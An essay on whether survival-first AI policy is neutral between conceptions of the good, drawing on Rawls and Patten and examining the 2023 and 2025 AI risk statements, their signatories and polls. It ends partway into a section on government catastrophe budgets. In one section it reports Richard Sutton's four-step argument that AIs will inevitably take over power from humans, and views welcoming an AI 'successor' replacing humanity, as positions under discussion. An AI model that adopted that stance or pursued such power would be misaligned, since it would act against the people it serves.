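# Neutral reasons and uneven effects in AI policy that puts survival first

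## What it means for a policy to be neutral

Liberal neutrality is the view that a state should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of how to live. "Liberal" here refers to the philosophical tradition of individual rights and limited government, not to a side in party politics. Philosophers call a person's or community's view of what makes a life worth living, whether religious or secular, a "conception of the good". One citizen may centre their life on prayer and another on scientific discovery. A neutral state makes laws that both must obey without judging which of them has chosen better.

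This old idea applies to some arguments for AI policy. A survival-first policy is one whose main stated reason is to prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, ahead of other goals. Its defenders can add that this reason does not depend on anyone's outlook, since the believer and the scientist both have to be alive to do what they care about. The reason may well be neutral, but a law that everybody has reason to want can still burden some people far more than others, or give power to a few. Whether such a law is neutral depends on what "neutral" means, and philosophers have used the word in at least four ways.

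### Why liberals want a neutral state

Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality, writes in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that its supporters extend the ideal of religious tolerance to every controversy about what gives value to life. Rudisill explains in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill* that there is a case for neutrality only when people disagree, care about being right, and recognise the rival judgments as legitimate. They might recognise them as legitimate because more than one answer could be right, because no answer is, or because the truth is too uncertain for anyone to rule the others out. Liberals think religion and many other questions about how to live meet these conditions.

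John Rawls drew a further argument from the nature of political power. In *Justice as fairness*, Rawls (2001) observes that people enter a political society by being born into it and leave it by dying, so they cannot treat its laws like the rules of a club they chose to join. Political power is also coercive, and in a democracy it belongs to all citizens equally. A majority that enforces its religion by law therefore uses power against dissenters that is equally theirs. Rawls considers the doctrine that there is no salvation outside the church, which might lead a believer to reject constitutional government altogether. He replies that the believer acts unreasonably by using shared power to impose the doctrine on people who can be expected to disagree. This reply leaves open whether the doctrine is true, so a believer could accept the reply and still hold the doctrine.

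Arguments like this one lead to the demand for public justification, which means defending a coercive rule with reasons that all reasonable people subject to it could accept. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, grounds such reasons in the civil interests that citizens share, which include personal security, safe possession of property, equal basic freedoms, a range of opportunities and enough to live on. Not being killed is part of security, so a survival-first policy has a good initial claim to rest on a shareable reason. But Rawls let citizens appeal to the methods and conclusions of science only "when these are not controversial" (quoted in Klosko, *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*). People who share an interest in survival can still disagree about whether a particular forecast of danger is good enough to justify coercion.

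### Aim, justification and effect

The political theorist Alan Patten, in his 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality*, gives a simple model of policy-making that helps distinguish the definitions of neutrality. The state adopts policy P with intentions I and can expect it to have effects E. A test of neutrality can be applied to the intentions, the policy or the effects.

Tests that look at intentions come in two versions:

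- Neutrality of aim: the state does not mean the policy to make any conception of the good more or less successful.
- Neutrality of justification: the basic reason for the policy does not rest on a judgment that some conception of the good is better or worse than others.

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification usually go together, but a policy can have one without the other. Suppose a government tries to shrink a sect because its members refuse vaccination and spread disease. The policy fails the test of aim because the government means to make one conception of the good less successful. It can still pass the test of justification, because the government's reason is public health and it hasn't judged whether the sect's way of life is good.

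A policy has neutrality of effect if, compared with some baseline situation, it leaves no conception of the good more or less successful than its rivals, whatever the state's reasons for adopting it. In Patten's formulation, a state can also comply by offsetting an uneven effect with another measure, such as a payment, an exemption or a further policy. Success can mean popularity, which is how many adherents a conception has, or what Patten calls realizability, which is how easy it is to live by. A tax on ritual candles, for example, might make a religion's observances harder to keep without reducing its membership.

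In *Political Liberalism* (1993, pp. 191–194), Rawls argued that basic institutions and public policy should be neutral in aim: nobody should design them to favour a particular comprehensive doctrine, his term for a whole religious, philosophical or moral outlook. He thought neutrality of effect was unattainable, because any just constitution will influence which doctrines gain adherents over the generations, and it is futile to try to cancel that influence out. Klosko notes that Rawls did not claim neutrality of procedure either, which would mean justifying the principles of justice only from values like impartiality and consistency. Rawls's principles include substantive moral claims about citizens as free and equal.

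Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect because some doctrines will lose followers even under just institutions. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and persecuting its rivals will die out in a free society, even if the state takes no action against it. Rawls would also have the children of a sect that wants to live apart from the modern world learn that they have liberty of conscience and that leaving the faith is not a crime, and some of them will presumably leave as a result. He accepted such losses, often with regret. He cared whether the people who hold a declining doctrine had just conditions in which to pursue it, and falling numbers alone do not prove that they lacked those conditions.

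### What Patten adds

Rawls's position leaves a policy's aim as the main test of neutrality, but Patten thinks any test of intentions is too permissive, and uses an established church as an example. Suppose legislators have no idea whether the majority religion is true or valuable. They establish it anyway because they expect that linking the state to the majority's church will raise the state's authority in many citizens' eyes and make it more effective at everything else it does. On Patten's analysis, this satisfies neutrality of intentions, because the legislators are pursuing social consequences they consider desirable. Yet the state has plainly taken sides by officially preferring one religion.

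The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) sets out a stricter version of the test. Under it, the state may not appeal to contested conceptions of the good, and it also may not pursue neutral ends by aiming to promote some permissible conceptions over others. This rules out building up a church in order to keep the peace. It is less clear that it rules out what Patten's legislators do, because they want to use the church's standing with the majority and might not care whether the church gains any members.

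Judging neutrality by a policy's effects has the opposite problem, because almost no policy passes. Legal protection of basic liberties makes it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to keep their members than if people could not leave. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals are not embarrassed by these effects and do not think the state owes compensation to those who lose out. Patten infers that liberals cannot really believe in a general duty to make policies neutral in their effects.

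Patten's third option, neutrality of treatment, concerns P, the policy itself. A policy is neutral in this sense if its rules accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, even if the results differ. Similarly, a philanthropist could treat two worthy projects equally by giving each the same sum. Dividing the money so that both come as close as possible to equal success would be a different rule, and would normally produce a different split.

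Patten then gives two examples in which the test of treatment and the older tests give different results. In one, the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. The state may have no wish to favour either and no opinion about which is better. The tax may not even lead anyone to change their way of life, so both may remain as popular as before. The state's rules are still less accommodating to the people paying 25%.

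The other example is the reverse, with equal treatment and very unequal effects. A local authority that had banned team sports on its field now lets any group sign up to play whatever sport it likes. Many residents want to play softball, and they now have somewhere to do it. The handful who want to play cricket have the same right to the field but are too few to make up a game, so the change does almost nothing for them. Patten thinks most people would say the authority has not taken sides, and that seems right.

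A state can treat conceptions of the good equally in several ways. It can stay out, setting general rules such as freedom of religion and leaving the rest to individuals and markets. It can help each group differently, building a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. Or it can provide things that are useful in nearly every way of life, which Patten calls generic entanglement. The fire service, for example, protects the synagogue along with everyone else's buildings.

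Whether a policy is neutral depends on its means as well as on whether everyone can use the benefit it provides. Defenders of survival-first policies could reasonably compare them to a fire service, since protection against extinction is as generic a good as one can think of. But a city could also protect all its residents from fire by banning candles, and this would burden the congregations that light candles when they pray. An appeal to survival does very little to determine which means a policy should use.

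### Neutral compared with what?

Any claim about a policy's effects needs a baseline. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, describes neutrality of effect as forbidding state actions that make a conception of the good more or less likely to flourish or die out than it would otherwise be. Whether a policy meets this standard can depend on whether "otherwise" means under the law as it stands, under no law at all, or under the best alternative law.

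Patten's tax rates illustrate the problem. Suppose the 15% and 25% rates have been in force for years and the legislature renews them. The renewal is neutral in effect if the baseline is existing law, because it changes nobody's position, but it clearly favours one way of life if the baseline is a single rate for everyone. Using existing law as the baseline tends to make whatever bias the law already contains count as neutral. Using fair law avoids that, but people must decide what fair law would be before they can say whether anything is neutral, and they will disagree about that too.

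With catastrophes there is an extra complication, since what would otherwise happen is itself uncertain. Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe without some rule and $q$ the lower probability with it. Consider a person who puts a value $V$ on avoiding the catastrophe and bears a cost $c$ under the rule. Compared with having no rule, that person's expected gain is

$$(p - q)V - c.$$

In an invented example, the rule cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, and its whole burden falls on a tenth of the population. If $V$ is large, even the people in that tenth are better off than with no rule, because a one-point better chance of staying alive is worth more to them than the burden they bear. But they bear ten times as much as they would under a different rule that gave the same protection and spread the burden evenly. A defender who compares the rule with no rule and a critic who compares it with the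 evenly spread one can both have their sums right. Showing that everyone is better off with the rule than without it therefore does not answer the critic's question.

The choice of $V$ is not neutral either. Someone who is very old, or who thinks an early death is a modest loss compared with eternal life, may value the same reduction in risk differently from other people. So a policy that lowers everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points may not benefit everyone equally.

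Neutrality of treatment avoids some of this because it compares the rules for different ways of life rather than the world before and after a policy. But it is also hard to measure. A flat 20% tax on sports equipment looks like equal treatment if one compares tax rates, but not if one compares the amounts paid, since polo players pay much more than runners. Patten claims only that a measure of inputs is available in some cases. He also acknowledges that the approach belongs to a family of theories on which justice concerns people's shares of resources rather than how well their lives or projects turn out. Someone who cares about outcomes will want the cricketers to get more help.

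### Uneven burdens

All four kinds of neutrality are about conceptions of the good. Many objections to AI policy are instead about uneven burdens, meaning that disadvantages, benefits or power are distributed unequally among groups, whether or not the groups' conceptions of the good differ. For example, one country may be unable to buy what another can, a firm may have to comply with a rule when its competitor does not, or an age group may have to make sacrifices for a benefit it will not live to see.

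People often confuse complaints about what a policy takes from people with complaints about what it does to their way of life. Suppose a government floods a valley to protect a city downstream, and the valley's residents have the same range of religions and ambitions as the rest of the country. They lose their homes, and if the government pays them nothing, they have suffered an injustice. But the flood hasn't put any conception of the good at a disadvantage, so it would be odd to say that the government has failed to be neutral between ways of life. Now suppose the valley belongs to a sect whose religion centers on living on that land. The sect can make the same complaint about lost homes, and it can add that the state has made its way of life nearly impossible. Rebuilding the houses elsewhere would meet the first complaint but do little to address the second.

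Of Patten's examples, a tax on lacrosse is the closest in structure to a survival-first policy. A local authority puts a special tax on the sport for purely fiscal reasons, because enthusiasts are keen enough to pay it, and spends the money on something essential, such as public education. Everyone has reason to want schools, and the authority has nothing against lacrosse. The tax still seems unfair, because there is no good answer to why lacrosse players in particular should pay for what everybody needs. The same question is just as good when a policy burdens a particular group for the sake of everyone's survival.

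Patten argues that the tax denies lacrosse enthusiasts a fair opportunity for self-determination, which means a fair chance to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. Patten rejects another explanation, that the authority has singled out certain people for worse treatment. Any lacrosse player can escape the tax by taking up another sport, so formally the law applies to an activity and not to a class of people. But nobody can escape a burden that depends on year of birth, and hardly anyone can easily escape one that depends on nationality. In those cases, the explanation Patten rejects may be correct.

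Uneven burdens need their own moral assessment, and philosophers and lawyers have tools for it that do not involve neutrality. One is the idea of indirect discrimination, in which a rule disadvantages a group without singling it out. Moreau, in *Indirect Discrimination*, argues that such a rule can deny people equal standing much as open discrimination does, for instance by unfairly subordinating them. A safety law that costs one company more than others may still be neutral between conceptions of the good, but that neutrality does not answer complaints about cost or power.

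### Does the state owe neutrality at all?

Perfectionists reject the demand for neutrality. They hold that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that the state may sometimes encourage the better ones. Joseph Raz, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, contends that valuable forms of life need political support and that many cherished parts of a culture might not survive under a strictly neutral state. George Sher denies that neutrality is either necessary or sufficient for stable cooperation or for preventing the abuse of power. Another objection challenges the claim that neutrality shows respect for persons. People can change their views, so a government that openly gives its reasons for favouring a sound ideal treats its citizens as able to think, which is arguably a way of respecting them.

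Perfectionists also have an answer to worries about fairness. Sher argues that if a government discourages a poor way of life and its followers move to a better one, they have lost nothing, since they now enjoy the advantages of the way of life the government favours. Arneson goes further and imagines a state that subsidises opera out of a windfall, at no cost to any taxpayer. It is hard to see who the victim would be in that case.

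Patten grants the perfectionists a lot, including, for the sake of argument, that the state's judgments about value are correct, but replies that it would take "a small miracle" for a policy of this kind to persuade everyone. Those who stay with the discouraged way of life pay the tax or the penalty and get none of the benefit. Their way of life also becomes more expensive and less rich because so many others have left it. Even the opera windfall might harm some people in this way, because if some fans of musicals switch to opera, tickets for musicals could become more expensive and the shows could get worse.

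For Patten, this is what philosophers call a *pro tanto* reason for neutrality, which means that it has weight in every case where it applies but other reasons can outweigh it. Patten would accept a modest subsidy that saved opera from vanishing, but would insist that it was still slightly unfair. The reason has more weight where a policy touches religion, sexuality, family, art or culture, and it does not protect conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination.

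Patten's argument for neutrality is limited as an argument against perfectionism, and Patten admits that critics of neutrality may never have meant to deny anything so moderate. It is useful for judging survival-first policies because it applies the duty of neutrality to ordinary public goals too, when a state pursues them in ways that accommodate some conceptions of the good less than others. So a government cannot discharge the duty by saying that its goal is safety and that it has no views about the good life. Patten thinks the duty binds governments and does not bind private individuals in the same way. On this view, it does not apply in the same way to private people who sign a public statement calling for survival to come first.

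For Patten, whether a government may depart from neutral treatment depends on how badly the departure damages people's fair opportunity to live by their own conceptions of the good, how important the goal is, and whether the goal can be reached through such a measure and in no other way. Few goals could be more important than preventing human extinction, and that importance counts for a great deal. But it doesn't show that a particular measure works, or that no less burdensome one would. If anything, it makes those questions easier to overlook.

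### Four questions for a survival-first policy

Most survival-first policies will raise issues of neutrality and of uneven burden at once. Four questions help to keep them apart.

1. What reason do the policy's defenders give? Preventing everyone's death is one reason. Keeping ahead of a rival country, or securing a splendid long-term future for humanity, is another, and defenders may offer several together.
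2. Who could reasonably reject that reason? A person might reject the value behind it, or accept the value and doubt the forecast, or accept both and deny that survival should come ahead of everything else.
3. How does the policy distribute costs, benefits and power? The answer should name the groups and the baseline. Power needs separate attention, because a group can receive full protection from a policy and still lose its say over how others run it.
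4. Could the government redraw the rule or offset its effects? If an exemption, a payment or a narrower rule would give the same protection with a less uneven result, then the appeal to survival supports the protection and does not, by itself, support the unevenness.

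## Two public statements on AI: is survival a reason everyone shares?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It sets a goal without specifying how to reach it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a specific measure: a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

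Comparing the two statements shows roughly how agreement changes when people who share a goal have to back a particular way of reaching it.

### Who signed

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the one-sentence 2023 statement was signed by the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did philosophers, climate scientists, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Leaders from Meta did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a short text might help. Because the text contains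 no policies, people who would disagree about every policy can also sign it.

Hinton and Bengio also signed the 2025 statement, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and had signed the 2023 statement. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names dozens of other signatories, none of whom runs a leading AI company. The list is otherwise broad. It includes Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; two evangelical leaders; an adviser to the Pope on AI; and Prince Harry. Tens of thousands of other people have also signed.

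So support seems to have fallen among the people whose work a ban would stop, with little sign of a fall elsewhere. But the lists of signatories are weak evidence. Different organisations collected them more than two years apart, and an executive's absence could mean that they opposed a ban, wanted to protect the business or never received an invitation.

The institute also released a national US poll in which 73% supported robust regulation of AI, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The drop from 73% to 64% is consistent with agreement narrowing as the demand becomes more specific, but 64% is still a clear majority. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, reported the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to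 come from subtracting the 5% from 100%, which would count anyone who wanted only mild regulation, or had no view, as an opponent of the race. The 64% is a closer measure of support for the statement, though it covers only the first of the statement's two conditions.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Tegmark says experts want to "ban" superintelligence. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings because it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, how much public support would be enough, or in which countries. A bill would have to settle these questions, and would probably lose some signatories' support as a result.

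### Why survival looks like a neutral reason

The case for treating survival as neutral is that everyone with a conception of the good wants somebody to be able to pursue it, and only living people can, whether the aim is prayer, science or raising a family. Everyone therefore has a reason to prevent extinction, whichever conception is correct. A government that acted on this reason alone would satisfy neutrality of justification.

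This argument contains two ideas. A person has to be alive to pursue her own aims, and other people have to be alive after her if those aims are to outlast her. The first idea alone gives almost everyone a stake in avoiding an AI catastrophe, whatever they think about humanity's long future, because a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill everyone now living. The second idea matters a lot to someone whose project will take centuries, and much less to someone who wants a good life and doesn't mind what comes later. Someone defending a policy can easily start with the first idea and end up relying on the second.

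Neither idea shows that survival should come first. Everybody needs food to pursue any aim, yet people fast for religious reasons, and mountaineers risk their lives to reach a summit. A person can need something for all their aims and still be unwilling to give up large parts of those aims to make it slightly more secure. The 2023 signatories asked only that the risk of extinction from AI be ranked alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is a more modest ranking than a survival-first policy needs.

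### Consensus and convergence

Public justification is a test for coercive rules, so it applies to a prohibition on superintelligence but hardly at all to a sentence about priorities. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a law passes if and only if every citizen has a sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient for a person if it has some support and is not defeated by anything else the person has reason to believe or value.

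Philosophers disagree about whether $R_i$ has to be the same for everyone. The consensus model requires that all citizens be able to accept the law for the same reason. The convergence model allows each person a different reason, even one that others reject. The encyclopedia compares convergence to a trade in which one person swaps apples for another's bananas. Both are better off, and neither needs to share the other's tastes or even know about them. Consensus is the more common view among philosophers, but *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier 2010) defends convergence.

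The 2023 sentence fits the consensus model because it offers everyone the same reason. The 2025 statement looks more like convergence. Its preamble mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and dignity, and national security before extinction. The signatories Hardin quotes also give different reasons. Russell talks about extinction, the former Irish president Mary Robinson about human rights and a common humanity, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt about companies that "groom our kids" and serve ads. They can all want the same prohibition without agreeing on what is wrong with superintelligence. The 2025 statement is therefore only partly a survival-first proposal.

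Convergence makes it easier to find reasons for a law, but it also allows more reasons against one. A consensus theorist can set aside an objection based on one person's private creed, but many convergence theorists would have to count it if other people can see why it is a reason by that person's own standards. The encyclopedia says the most powerful objection to public justification is that hardly any law will survive if so many reasons can defeat one. The philosopher Gerald Gaus replied that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to no rule, so thinking a law second-best is no reason to reject it altogether.

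Gaus's reply works less well for superintelligence than for property law, because some people would rather have no rule. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, analyse a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes technology can solve every material problem and treats regulatory overreach as an enemy. Someone with this outlook may well consider a prohibition worse than no rule.

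Under both models, theorists correct for some mistakes by asking what a person would have reason to accept if she had good information and reasoned well, so an objection based on a plain falsehood does not count. Most of them also define the public as the citizens of one state and leave out future generations. On that approach, the interests of people who do not yet exist can justify a prohibition only if someone now living has a reason to care about them.

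### People who would welcome a successor

Some people reject the idea that a good future needs humans in it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2025. (Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, signed the 2023 sentence.) In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that AIs or augmented humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now:

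1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton then calls the shift from beings that reproduce to beings that are designed one of the great stages in the history of the universe, and says people should be proud of bringing it about. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay in which David A. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA.

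Others share this outlook. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article of May 2026, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When a former member of Congress told the audience that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, the organiser replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

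Sutton's four steps are factual claims. If they are right, a permanent prohibition will fail whatever anyone values. His pride in the outcome is a judgment about the good, and it conflicts with the neutral argument's premise that every worthwhile aim needs living humans. Sutton thinks designed minds could carry on the work of understanding the universe. A government that acts to keep the human species going therefore takes a side against his conception of the good.

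But a government can try to stop AI from killing people without taking that side. Suppose that over several centuries people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, and left the world to AIs that had never harmed them. A government that valued the continuation of the species would have a reason to intervene, but one that only wanted to protect people from being killed would not. The 2023 sentence refers simply to extinction, which covers both killing and voluntary decline, although the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that the signatories had killing in mind.

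Sutton told Patel that if there is change, it should be voluntary and not imposed on people. So Sutton, too, has a good reason to oppose a project that might kill people who never agreed to it. Sutton also thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants, which counts against a prohibition. But a company that builds superintelligence also decides the future for people who wanted something else. Some people don't get the future they want either way, and being killed is a much worse imposition than having to wait for superintelligence.

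### Believers, and people who doubt the forecast

A believer who expects God to save the faithful whenever the world ends would not lose her deepest hope if humanity went extinct. She still has ordinary reasons not to want an AI to kill her or her neighbours, and her religion very likely forbids gambling with other people's lives. So survival is a reason for her too, though she may give it less weight than someone who thinks death is the end.

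A second believer is harder to accommodate. He is sure that God will not let humanity perish before the appointed time, so he thinks a prohibition is pointless. His objection is a belief about what will happen rather than about the good, but he can't support it with standards of evidence that other citizens share. A consensus theorist would exclude it, and critics of that model complain that such exclusions burden religious citizens unfairly. A convergence theorist might have to let his belief count against the law, but would also let other believers support a prohibition on religious grounds. The two evangelical leaders who signed in 2025, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, do not mention extinction in the remarks that Hardin quotes. Moore calls building superintelligence dangerous, immoral and unnecessary, and Kim worries about losing AI's potential to relieve suffering.

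Many academic critics agree that survival matters but doubt the forecast. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and concluded that many made bold claims with little support. They also found that the papers rarely discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want attention to shift from the worst conceivable outcome to how AI is embedded in society now. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their review cannot show how well the claims fit later systems. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questions each step of the standard argument, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that lead it to kill people.

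People with identical values can end up on opposite sides solely because they disagree about how much a rule cuts the risk. A person's expected gain from a rule is $(p - q)V - c$. Suppose two people both value avoiding the catastrophe at a thousand times what the rule costs them, so that $V = 1{,}000c$. If one thinks the rule cuts the risk by a percentage point, she expects to gain $0.01 \times 1{,}000c - c = 9c$. If the other thinks it cuts the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, he expects to lose $0.9c$. Telling him that everybody needs to be alive wouldn't change his mind, because he already agrees.

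In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that probabilities like the first person's number are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened, not measured frequencies such as how often a coin lands heads. They are right, and this makes Rawls's restriction to uncontroversial science awkward for the defender of a prohibition. But governments often have to plan for things that have never happened, and a government that ignores a risk because nobody can measure it is in practice treating the risk as small.

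Disputes about priority mix facts and values. One person may rank AI below climate change because she thinks money spent on climate does more good, a claim that evidence could in principle settle. Better forecasting would not change the mind of another person who agrees about the effects of both but thinks a government should correct injustices it is already committing before it protects against a future disaster.

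### Values inside the definitions

In *Democratising Risk*, a chapter first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers have built their own values into the term "existential risk". People often use the term as if it meant only the risk of extinction, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the standard definition, also includes the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable development. Under this definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, even though many people would call that society a success.

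Cremer and Kemp trace Bostrom's definition to three beliefs: that posthuman lives could be more valuable than present ones, that total well-being is what matters, and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. They think few people hold all three. They acknowledge that few surveys ask what the wider public wants from the far future, so this is more a plausible guess than a finding. Later definitions avoid Bostrom's commitments by referring only to humanity's "potential" or to "expected value". Cremer and Kemp consider this worse in one respect, because somebody still has to decide what the potential is, and readers can no longer see whose values went into the decision.

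This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the two public statements, because both refer to extinction, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding that. It starts to apply if a defender of either statement appeals to humanity's potential instead. Bostrom has argued that permanently ruling out a transition to posthuman life might itself be an existential catastrophe. On that view, a prohibition on superintelligence that nobody ever lifted could be one of the disasters it was meant to prevent, while a signatory like Moore would not consider it a disaster.

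Müller and Spielkamp make a related charge, which they call the "illusion of neutrality", against longtermism. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They appear to take no side because they focus on outcomes that almost everyone considers bad. But they multiply even a small probability of extinction by a vast number of future lives, and no present concern can compete with the result. Human dignity and rights lose out because nobody can include them in the calculation, even though many moral theories hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of rights.

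This is a strong objection to the arithmetic, but it has less force against a person who just doesn't want an AI to kill her or her children, because her reason doesn't depend on a calculation. Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that such talk suits AI companies, because it focuses on risks that do not threaten their profits. The 2023 sentence fits that suspicion fairly well, because chief executives could sign it without changing anything they did. The 2025 statement doesn't fit, since its signatories want to forbid what several of those companies say they are trying to build.

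In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), John P. Nelson, a policy scholar at Oregon State University, complains that the 2023 signatories agreed only on the lowest common denominator. He writes that nobody could disagree with their sentence and that it does nothing to reduce the risk. He would start instead from public values, the goals that almost everyone in a political community already endorses. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens and found that over 90% supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion and physical safety, among other things, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care.

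Physical safety is on that list, so survival is a public value by Nelson's test. The list also has the weakness that Nelson finds in the 2023 sentence, since people who all endorse liberty and equality disagree about what to do when the two conflict. Nelson knows this, and relies on public deliberation and experiments by individual US states to turn values into rules. Nelson adds that survival is one of many widely shared values. The fact that everyone accepts it is therefore not a reason to put it ahead of the others.

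The 2023 sentence also had more effect than Nelson suggests. Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. A statement too vague to guide policy can still influence what politicians talk about, which some critics fear.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments on 10,800 people in 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

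The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

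Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.051$). The third study, which had more participants, found no such drop.

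Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that messages about extinction have not led to sustained mobilisation. Survival may therefore move few people to act, even if nearly everyone can accept it as a reason.

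The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards. They don't show whether it changes what institutions do. A participant can rate both risks highly, but a legislature that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. That would be evidence of crowding out only if the foundation would otherwise have spent some of the money on the harms that concern Müller and Spielkamp.

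## A government budget for preventing catastrophe, set by cost-benefit analysis

A government that ranks extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war must still decide how much to spend on preventing each. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose setting the amount by cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Officials estimate a measure's cost, put a money value on its benefits, including the deaths it would prevent, and compare the two. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure against global catastrophe that passes this test.

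### Why they leave out future generations

Like longtermists, Shulman and Thornley want more spending on prevention, but they think governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument from the vast number of future lives at stake. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument also "overshoots", because if the loss is that large, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a minuscule reduction in the risk.

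Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government that took the argument seriously might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that added slightly to the risk of catastrophe, or build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. They call such a programme "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and sustain it.

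That objection is mainly about feasibility, and voters sometimes refuse to pay for things they ought to pay for. A stronger objection is based on public justification. Someone who thinks it isn't bad if possible people never exist has no reason to accept heavy taxes that could be justified only by the belief that it is bad.

Shulman and Thornley therefore rely on the least demanding shared reason for avoiding a catastrophe, which is that people now alive want to stay alive. A longtermist can share this reason, although she'll probably think the resulting budget is too small. They ask her to accept that budget anyway and not to lobby privately for more, so that other citizens can trust the arrangement.

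She may still try to change people's minds. Shulman and Thornley would count "altruistic willingness to pay", which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

### The risks and the price of reducing them

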